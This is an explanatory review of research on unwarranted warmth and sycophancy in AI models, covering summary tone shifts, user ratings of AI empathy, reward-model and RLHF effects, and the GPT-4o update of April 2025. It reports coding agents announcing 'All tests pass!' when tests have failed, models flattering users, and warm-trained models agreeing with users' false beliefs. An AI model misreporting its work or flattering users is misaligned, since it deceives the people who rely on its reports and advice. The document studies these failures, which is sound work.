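A summary's tone can be checked against its source. For example, a summary of an angry customer review shouldn't sound pleased. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases.

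The shifts behind that figure were almost evenly split between positive and negative, so they don't support the idea that assistants make everything sound nicer. Averaged over the four models and both kinds of text, the summary was more positive than its source in 10.9% of cases and more negative in 11.0%. The news summaries leaned slightly towards the positive. The review summaries leaned towards the negative, mainly because one model, Phi-3-mini, turned 21% of all reviews from positive to neutral. No model turned more than 4% of its sources positive.

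Nearly two thirds of the changes were towards neutral. This flatness may not be a fault, because a summary can report a feeling without expressing it. For example, "The reviewer loves the headphones but finds the case flimsy" is a neutral sentence about a delighted customer. GPT-4o-mini must also have made some mistakes, and each one could look like a change of tone.

Alessa and colleagues found another way a summary could become too positive. The summaries resembled the beginning of the source more closely than the middle or the end, and in about 6% of cases the difference between the beginning and the middle was marked. If a review starts by praising the sound quality and ends with a battery that died after a week, a summary that concentrates on the opening will be too favourable even if every phrase in it is restrained.

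The study tested GPT-3.5-turbo, Phi-3-mini and two small versions of Llama 3, all far less capable than the assistants of late 2026. Newer models may well follow their sources more closely. They may also be more inclined to add warmth, which these results can't rule out.

### Praise and progress reports

The evidence about feedback and work reports is more anecdotal. Writers complain that assistants call ordinary drafts compelling, and academics complain that AI-written peer reviews are full of praise for every manuscript. The case of Claude Sonnet 4.6 congratulating an engineer on a simple sum is documented, but the researchers chose it to illustrate a definition, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Complaints don't show this either, because people post screenshots when an assistant overpraises something as trivial as a shopping list, but rarely when it gives them sensible corrections.

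To measure inflated praise, a researcher could give an assistant essays of known quality and check whether it praises the worse ones less. If a failing essay and a prizewinning one both receive "This is a really strong piece", neither writer can use the praise to judge their work.

Programmers have a similar complaint about coding agents (assistants that write and run software on their own) that announce success with a row of tick marks when the program still doesn't work. Some of these announcements are false, such as "All tests pass!" when three of the 12 tests have failed.

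An accurate report can still have the wrong tone. Suppose a programmer asked an agent to repair a login page, and the three tests that still fail are the ones that check the login. "Fantastic progress! 9 of 12 tests now pass!" is accurate, but it treats a failure as good news. "The login still doesn't work. The other nine tests pass" reports the same result in a fitting tone. A researcher could detect a false report automatically by running the tests, but to recognise misplaced celebration, they would need to know what the programmer had asked for.

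## How do people respond to unwarranted warmth?

When people compare comforting messages written by AI models and by humans, they usually rate the AI's messages higher. But users also complain about this kind of language, as they did when GPT-5.2 told them to take a breath. This is partly because the situations differ. Most of the ratings concern replies to someone who had described a painful problem, while the complaints about GPT-5.2 came from people who only wanted information. Tastes also differ, and some people enjoy warmth or praise that others find grating.

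### Ratings of AI comfort

Desmond Ong and colleagues reviewed this research in *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026). Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effect sizes in the meta-analysis behind the review favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.54 means that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated higher than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

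The results in medicine are similar. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies. In 13 of them, raters found a chatbot more empathic than doctors, nurses or other staff; the other two concerned dermatology. The pooled gap was 0.87 standard deviations, which means a chatbot's reply had a 73% chance of being rated more empathic than a human's.

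Readers evidently recognise sympathy in an AI's reply and think well of it. Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters also judged the models' replies more appropriate than those of the psychology graduates, which comes closer to testing whether the tone was warranted. But the posts all asked for support, so these ratings don't show how people respond to unwarranted warmth.

Another limit of the medical studies is that every rater was an observer, not the patient who had asked the question. Nearly all the studies also used untested measures, often a single question about how empathetic the reply was. Such a question can't detect excessive warmth, so three paragraphs of comfort for someone who asked what time a funeral starts might well get the highest score.

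Length also affects how empathetic a reply seems. In a 2023 study, health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's replies empathetic, compared with 4.6% of replies that doctors had posted on Reddit. But ChatGPT's typical reply was 211 words long and the doctors' was 52, as Quartz pointed out in July 2026. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, brief chatbot replies had no statistically significant advantage over replies from surgeons and other clinicians.

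Most of these studies also covered only one exchange. They can show that a reader finds one message more empathic than another, but not whether that message comforted the patient or how it would seem to someone who reads similar messages every day.

### When readers know that the writer is an AI

Most raters in these studies did not know who had written each reply. Telling them usually lowers the AI's ratings. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies about emotional situations from their own lives. An AI wrote all the replies, but participants found them more empathic and supportive when told that a person had written them.

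People may value sympathy from a chatbot less because the chatbot doesn't give up time and energy to offer it, as a friend does when sitting through a difficult conversation. *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, from the Association for Psychological Science, discusses this explanation. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes another, that people use sympathy to judge how close and committed someone will be in future. "I'm so sorry" from a friend suggests that the friend will still be there next week, but it doesn't suggest this when it comes from an assistant.

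Labeling advice as AI-written doesn't always lower its ratings. In an experiment in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice for overall quality, whether it was labeled as AI or human. The researchers had expected the AI label to lower the ratings. By contrast, Howcroft and colleagues cite a study of online support chats in which AI-assisted replies lost their advantage once users learned that AI was involved.

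People who use an assistant know that it's an AI, so blind ratings may overstate how well they receive its sympathy. Ong and colleagues also found that people prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it or have rated the AI's empathy higher.

### Does warmth change what people think?

A comforting reply can also affect what someone does next. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this in three experiments on personal conflicts. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel of their own with an approving or disapproving model for eight rounds.

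The table shows how much approval changed their answers, compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

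Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Even so, participants rated the approving replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

These effects come mainly from approval rather than tone. In the first experiment, half the replies of each kind used warm, human-like wording and half used neutral, machine-like wording. The wording had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends. The experiment was large enough that it should have detected an effect close to the size of approval's, but it could have missed a small one. The only significant result for tone was that approval raised participants' trust in the adviser's integrity less when the wording was warm.

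Judging by Cheng and colleagues' results, a developer who makes an approving assistant sound cooler probably won't make it less harmful. The results also give no sign that warmth makes a reply that disagrees with the user less effective. But the study varied how human the reply sounded, not whether its warmth suited the occasion, so it didn't test mismatch directly. It also had no neutral reply for comparison, because readers often took neutral replies as quiet approval. Some of the gap between approving and disapproving replies may therefore come from disapproval making people humbler.

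Labelling replies as AI-written didn't protect people either. In the second experiment, participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the dispute just as much.

Warmth and approval are harder to separate outside the laboratory. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a user admits they may have done something wrong and the model answers, "You did what's right for you." The reply is comforting, but it also approves of what the user did. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave an approving AI and a neutral one identical instructions about tone. People who discussed a personal problem with the approving one still felt that it offered more understanding and care. Some of what users perceive as warmth may therefore just be agreement.

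### Mismatched voices and cheerful bots

An older experiment tested mismatched emotion more directly. Nass, Jonsson and colleagues (2005) put 40 people in a driving simulator with a talking car (details in Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, 2005, *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*). Before driving, half watched happy video clips and half watched sad or disturbing ones. As they drove, a recorded passenger called Chris made 36 remarks, such as asking how they thought the car was performing. Chris said the same words to everyone, but sounded energetic to half of each group and subdued to the rest.

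Drivers whose mood matched the voice had less than half as many accidents as the others. They also talked to it more and felt more alert. Because the words never changed, the difference must come from the tone of voice or from chance.

The accident result could plausibly be due to chance, since there were only about ten drivers for each combination of mood and voice, and the result is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A test of how quickly drivers responded to a car horn pointed the same way but did not reach that threshold. The simulator was also a PlayStation racing game. The experiment supports the idea that a chirpy voice can distract someone who is upset, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Jonsson and colleagues also warned that a voice that changed too quickly to match the driver's mood would seem manic.

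In *Bots with Feelings* (2022), Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang reasoned that customers may catch a cheerful service agent's good mood, which improves their opinion of the service, but may also notice that the cheer is not what they expected, which worsens that opinion. Across three laboratory experiments, cheerfulness helped a bot less than it helped a human employee, because customers didn't expect a machine to have feelings. The effect also depended on the kind of relationship a customer expected with the agent. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) concludes that a happy chatbot could make a customer unhappy, since a business rarely knows what a particular customer expects.

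According to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*, the experiments took place in 2019 and 2020, before most people had used anything like ChatGPT. Expectations have probably changed since then. People who have read "I'm so sorry to hear that" from an assistant many times won't be surprised by it, but they may be tired of it.

### Does the appeal wear off?

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people may not notice the models' template for empathy the first few times, but will after several conversations. If so, a study that shows each person only one reply would miss the annoyance that comes from noticing the template.

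The best evidence on repeated exposure comes from a four-week trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship with the user and others avoided one. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotion, talked about themselves and claimed experiences they couldn't have had, so they differed from the others in more than warmth.

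At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to four points. About half of that change came from people tiring of the friendlier versions, and the rest from people warming to the colder ones. Participants never found the friendlier versions more helpful.

Participants were sadder about conversations ending if they had talked to a relationship-seeking version, and this difference grew during the month even as their enjoyment declined. A company that judged warmth by how much users would miss the assistant might therefore conclude that the warmth was working well.

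Other studies point in different directions:

- In a 2021 experiment by Croes and Antheunis, people liked a chatbot less as they talked to it seven times over three weeks, according to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).
- Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal topics with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those assigned an approving or neutral one felt slightly more understood as time went on, most of all with the approving one. Their other ratings, such as how good they felt afterwards, stayed level or fell a little.
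- In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), people assigned to ChatGPT gave it the lowest ratings for empathy at the start, but those ratings rose by 57%. They may not have looked for empathy in it before they used it to talk about their feelings.
- *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) followed users of an exercise-coaching chatbot for six weeks. They rated it as more empathic over time but were less interested in it, though neither trend was clearly significant. Eighteen participants didn't finish, and if the bored ones left first, the remaining ratings would look too favourable.

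Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood as the month went on, the opposite of Ibrahim and colleagues' result. The studies used different models and topics, so it's hard to say why their results differ.

People therefore seem to enjoy warmth less when it's repeated, but they don't reliably come to dislike it. After 20 conversations, Kirk and colleagues' participants still found the friendlier versions slightly more engaging. But they had only one chat a day. A programmer who asks an assistant 40 questions in an afternoon might tire of "Great question!" much sooner, and none of these studies tested that.

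### Are raters different from recipients?

Observers may also misjudge how a reply feels to the person receiving it. They have nothing at stake and don't have to read past the sympathy to find an answer they need. They may not even know what the person felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared human and AI annotators' labels for the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Agreement was at best fair, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45. An observer who wrongly thinks a writer is distressed will approve of comfort that the writer finds odd.

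This explanation is somewhat persuasive, but recipients often like AI comfort too. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' third experiment and in Ibrahim and colleagues' studies preferred the approving replies to problems from their own lives. Perhaps it matters more whether people came to talk about a personal problem or to get something done.

### Do users simply differ?

Some people enjoy unwarranted warmth that others can't stand. Caddy (2026), in *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, found assistants' constant praise annoying and then met people who love it. Neither that article nor the complaints about GPT-5.2 show how common each reaction is.

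Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled AIs, one approving, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the approving AI, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to want objective advice. All three AIs had the same instructions on tone, so the choices reflect preferences for approval, and preferences for warmth might divide people differently.

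Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of warmth also matters, since participants liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best and were put off by the most intense ones. On the researchers' scale, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. The average assistant may therefore be about as warm as the average person likes but still annoy people by being warm at the wrong moments.

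That would fit the complaints about GPT-5.2. Differences between users probably explain why one person enjoys praise that irritates another, but the same person may also want different things at different times. Someone who welcomes sympathy after a break-up may resent it the next day when asking for help with a router. These experiments didn't compare the two reactions in the same people, so they can't show how much of the annoyance depends on the person and how much on the request.

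## How does training produce the habit?

Unwarranted warmth probably comes from several stages of an assistant's training. The training text includes a lot of polite and sympathetic writing, developers ask for supportive replies, and users tend to vote for cheerful ones. Optimisation can then turn users' modest preference into a strong habit. Most of the research concerns the later stages, and much of it is about agreement or writing style instead of emotional tone.

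### Human text and example replies

A language model first learns conventions of tone in pretraining. The text it trains on includes condolence letters that open with "I'm so sorry", customer service emails that thank people for getting in touch, and forum posts in which strangers tell each other that it isn't their fault. A model that can predict such text can also produce it, even before anyone has trained it to be an assistant.

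Later training may strengthen these tendencies more than it creates them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B comes to repeat a user's wrong answer. The components that carry the user's stated opinion were already active in the pretrained model, but the effect of the ten strongest more than doubled after fine-tuning. The components that retrieve the model's own answer barely changed. Warmth may develop in a similar way, but the study covered only agreement.

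Developers then ask for warmth on purpose. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 2025, says the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and concedes that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects. Developers put such aims into written guidelines, and *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that crowdworkers have to interpret them. A guideline such as "be supportive" is much easier to apply to every reply than only to those that call for support. Someone writing an example reply about a router might well add a friendly opening, since it seems harmless and meets the guideline.

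Training examples can directly shape a model's habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock pattern in one open model's fiction, involving lighthouses and the name Elias, to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. A similar search might show where "you're not broken" comes from, but only a developer with the training data could run it.

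### What people vote for

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues examined in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* whether cheerful replies win more of these votes. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and sort the chatbot's tone into one of five classes, from very negative (such as angry or sarcastic) to very positive (extremely enthusiastic). They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the content was good or bad news.

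The table shows how often a reply with the tone on the left beat a reply with the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very positive** | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| **Positive** | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| **Neutral** | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| **Negative** | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| **Very negative** | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

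Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Oddly, very negative replies also beat neutral ones, though narrowly. Chen and colleagues suspect this comes from requests such as "Roast me", where users reward a chatbot that joins in the negativity over one that politely avoids it. If so, voters care whether the tone suits the request, at least when they have asked for a particular tone.

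These figures are observational, so they don't show that a cheerful tone causes replies to win votes. Very positive replies may have come from better models or been longer. The "negative" class also includes dismissive replies, which may have lost because they were unhelpful.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a method from Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It predicts each vote from the two competing models and the differences in style between their replies. A very positive tone still helped and a neutral one still hurt, but the effects were small. The coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the 0.029 for a very positive tone. When Chen and colleagues left out length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, which suggests that part of a very positive tone's apparent advantage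 comes from the length and neat formatting that tend to accompany it. Emojis made almost no difference. Li and colleagues caution that the method can't remove unmeasured influences, and they would like to run randomised trials.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested a related quality, receptiveness, in an experiment that rewrote replies to people's moral dilemmas to sound more receptive without changing the verdict. Participants liked the rewritten versions better. The improvement was large for comments by people but only 0.13 points for replies by models, probably because those were already far more receptive. So a receptive manner can win approval on its own, but a model that is already very receptive gains little from becoming more so. People also rate AI sympathy highly when someone has asked for support, which would push training in the same direction.

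### From votes to behaviour

A modest preference can have a large effect once a developer optimises for it. Suppose that tone alone explained the 64% win rate. A reward model turns win rates into scores with the standard Bradley-Terry formula, in which the gap between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other:

reward gap = ln(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 0.58

Training towards high scores also carries a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use the standard formula for the ideal result:

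new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows a bigger change.

Say the original model gives a very positive reply 20% of the time and a neutral one 80% of the time. At β = 0.2, the bonus multiplies the weight of the very positive replies by exp(0.58 / 0.2), or about 18. Their weight rises from 20 to about 355, while the neutral replies stay at 80. The new share of very positive replies is 355 / 435, or about 82%.

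| β | Share of very positive replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

When voters prefer cheer by less than two to one, the trained model is cheerful more than four times out of five. The exact figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If a cheerful tone alone won only 55% of votes, the model would be cheerful 41% of the time at β = 0.2, still double the original share. Real training also only approximates the formula, and companies combine several reward signals.

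So far the calculation treats every request alike. Suppose instead that one user announces a new job and another asks whether a visa is still valid, when it has in fact expired. The original model is very positive in 60% of its replies to the first and 5% of its replies to the second. A reward model that ignores content adds 0.58 for cheer in both cases. One that is sensitive to context might add 0.58 for the new job and subtract 0.58 for the visa. At β = 0.2, the results are very different:

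| Request | Very positive before training | After a bonus that ignores content | After a reward that depends on context |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job | 60% | 96% | 96% |
| Expired visa | 5% | 48% | 0.3% |

With the indiscriminate bonus, the model's answers are still more cheerful about the job than about the visa, but nearly half of its visa answers are now very positive in tone. A preference that is reasonable on average can thus produce a mismatch in particular cases.

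Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general rule behind this arithmetic in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Training makes a behaviour more common on a given request if the replies that show it carry more reward-weight, on average, than the replies that don't. The original model must also show the behaviour sometimes, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever bonus multiplies it.

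### Training on heart reactions

Meta has tested something close to this on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot will put a heart on a reply. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three.

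In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the strongest received 28% more. When the researchers read the replies, the most visible change was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. Training too hard for hearts also led to repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both heart-trained versions scored lower than the baseline on helpfulness and safety.

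This is better evidence than the Chatbot Arena votes, because the researchers controlled the weight and assigned users to versions at random. But users gave hearts to only about one reply in 1,000, mostly when they were bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. Someone irritated by a bubbly answer about a visa would leave no heart, but nearly every other reply gets no heart either, so hearts record delight much better than annoyance. Han and colleagues warn that their reward model, used alone, would overweight "a narrow dimension mainly capturing positive tone".

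Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot would presumably both give more hearts and return.

### Do reward models take context into account?

Real reward models seem to fall between the indiscriminate and sensitive ones in the visa example. Their scores reflect what a request calls for when that is obvious, but much less reliably when it isn't.

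Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Positive words scored higher. When the question asked for the *worst* thing ever, negative words scored higher, so these models don't add a fixed bonus for positive language. This was an easy test, though, because the question itself specifies whether the answer should be positive or negative, while a researcher who pastes in a rejection letter and asks "What does this mean?" doesn't specify a tone.

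Christian and colleagues also found that for the "greatest" question, most of the models distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones. They suggest that asking raters only which reply is better, not which is worse, may make reward models better at telling good replies apart than bad ones.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) provides a harder test. It has four replies in different styles to each of 1,097 requests, with the request reworded so that only one style suits it. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a casual, wordy one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models scored the suitable reply above an unsuitable one in 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked the suitable reply first among all four 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The styles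 varied in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure but not in warmth, so reward models might do better or worse on emotional tone.

*EVALUESTEER* (2025), by Ghate, Liu and colleagues, tested whether a reward model can follow a particular user's preferences, with warmth as one of four styles. Given only the preferences that mattered for a question, the best models picked the right reply more than 99% of the time. Given the user's full profile, with about 200 statements of values and four of style, they did so less than 75% of the time. The 99% partly reflects the design, because the researchers kept only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly under those conditions. The drop is more informative, because it suggests that the models can act on a preference for plain or warm replies but have trouble picking out the relevant clue from many others. Judging the tone of a long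 conversation requires the same skill.

Some of the reward seems not to depend on the request. *RRM* (2024) reports that ordinary training does not reliably separate what raters liked about a reply to a particular prompt from features unrelated to the prompt, such as length and format. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds "overly agreeable tone" to these features.

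The evidence suggests that training also has mixed effects on agreement. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions on which the user had stated a false belief, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then generated several new replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more replies, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The same reward model can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic about one subject and less so about another. If cheer works the same way, training would add it in some situations and remove it in others, and its average level would be a poor guide to either.

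Trained models don't add cheer to everything. *CLEAR* (2025) had Llama 3.1 improve people's written arguments and found that it mostly made their tone more neutral. We would expect this from a model that has learned which tone goes with which kind of writing, because argument editing has a familiar, sober style. Unwarranted warmth is more likely when the task has no familiar style to follow, as with a short personal question.

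### Why replies become more alike

Preference training also tends to reduce variety, partly because people like typical text. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from a public dataset. Raters had judged the two replies in each pair equally correct, but they still tended to find a reply more helpful if a pretrained model was more likely to write it. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar things and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to take in.

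To see what this does to a model, Zhang and colleagues suppose that the reward includes a bonus for typical text, equal to α times the logarithm of a reply's original probability. Putting this bonus into the standard formula raises the original probability to a power:

γ = 1 + α / β

Their two estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, γ is 4. For example, there might be three equally good ways to begin a reply to someone with a problem. The original model opens with "I'm sorry to hear that" 50% of the time, goes straight to the answer 30% of the time and asks a question 20% of the time. Raising these shares to the fourth power and rescaling them gives 87%, 11% and 2%. The plain answer and the question become much rarer, even though nobody rated them worse. These figures are rough, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per word fragment and not for whole replies.

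This sharpening happens separately for each request, so it doesn't fully explain why models use one template for many problems. But the most typical replies to a break-up and to losing a job are probably much alike, with sympathy, a restatement of the problem and advice. A model that gives the most typical reply each time will repeat itself. That may be one reason why models from three companies shared a template in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study, since the companies presumably train on similar text and employ raters with similar tastes.

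The reward models in Christian and colleagues' study had the same leaning. For each of three questions, at least seven of the ten gave higher scores to more common English words. The researchers suspect that the leaning comes from pretraining, since developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model.

Studies of variety in replies mostly attribute its loss to preference training, not to the earlier fine-tuning on example replies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites research in which fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40 to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test, all the answers to the same question had the same meaning. Some of this sameness may be harmless, because many factual questions have only one good answer.

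The loss of variety isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be too varied or too uniform, and that further training on examples can correct both faults. It agrees that preference training reduces variety, and argues that collecting more votes won't help because a larger group of raters would still prefer conventional replies.

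### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of tone shows how these influences can combine in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Late on Sunday 27 April, after seeing problems with the update, it changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

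OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, published within days, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, it said, the model gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies.

OpenAI's second account, on 2 May, described the training. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It had also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

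A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, as OpenAI points out. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because the user might be rewarding a correct answer, a kind word or a compliment, and has no second reply to compare. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

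OpenAI's checks before release relied on similar signals. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though a model trained to be liked will tend to pass that kind of trial. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

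OpenAI's account is credible, since the company had access to the training and was admitting a mistake, but it doesn't establish how much the thumbs data mattered. OpenAI called the account an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Meta's experiment is more informative on that point because only one weight differed between its versions. Much of what users objected to in GPT-4o was sycophancy itself, so the episode is only partly a case of mismatched tone.

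### Did training for distress cause the soothing?

GPT-5.2's habit of telling calm people to take a breath looks different from GPT-4o's flattery. It may have arisen because OpenAI trained its later models to respond gently to users in distress, and the gentleness spread to everyone else. The main support for this hypothesis is the order of events. At the end of its second post-mortem, OpenAI observed that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, and promised to make this use a more meaningful part of its safety work. The complaints about soothing came later. The promise shows what OpenAI intended, but not what the training consisted of or what effect it had.

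The mechanism is plausible, because distress is fairly rare and hard to recognise in text. Suppose that one message in 100 comes from someone in distress, and that a model soothes 95% of those people and 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 messages, it would soothe 95 people who needed it and 495 who didn't, so 84% of its soothing would be misplaced. These numbers are invented, but the proportion would be high for any rare condition. A developer might accept it, because missing a suicidal user is much worse than annoying someone who only wanted technical help.

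However, some of the habit predates any such training. In Burns and colleagues' study from May 2025, the month of OpenAI's promise, all of GPT-4o's replies to patients contained some compassion. Training models to respond to distress could have strengthened that tendency or changed its wording, but it can't have created it. Raters' general preference for warmth could also explain the soothing without any special training.

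A developer could test whether the examples about distress cause the habit by training two copies of the same model, one with those examples and one without, and giving both a large set of calm requests. If only the first copy offered emotional reassurance, for example by telling someone with a broken router that they were not alone, the examples would be the cause.

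## Can tone be changed without changing substance?

A careful editor can make a letter warmer without changing its facts. Developers who train a model to be warmer have less control, because training one habit can alter others. In one set of experiments, warmer models gave more wrong answers and agreed more often with users' mistakes. Other experiments have made models warmer with little loss of accuracy. Tone can therefore be changed without changing substance, but the two often change together unless a developer works to separate them.

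### Training models to be warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested five models, from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o. The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations that people had shared online. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply more warmly, as the user's closest friend would, while preserving the exact meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the warm replies and compared it with its original version.

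Both versions answered questions from four sets. The original models got 4% to 35% wrong, depending on the set. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between models and question sets. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions.

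The researchers also added remarks to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, and others stated a wrong answer as the user's belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
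| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the accuracy gap between the original and warm models, while anger and happiness did not significantly change it. This is worrying because warm assistants are most likely to be designed for sad users. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, but the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

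### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the training examples contain, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

The first check was for general damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

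The second concerned length. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

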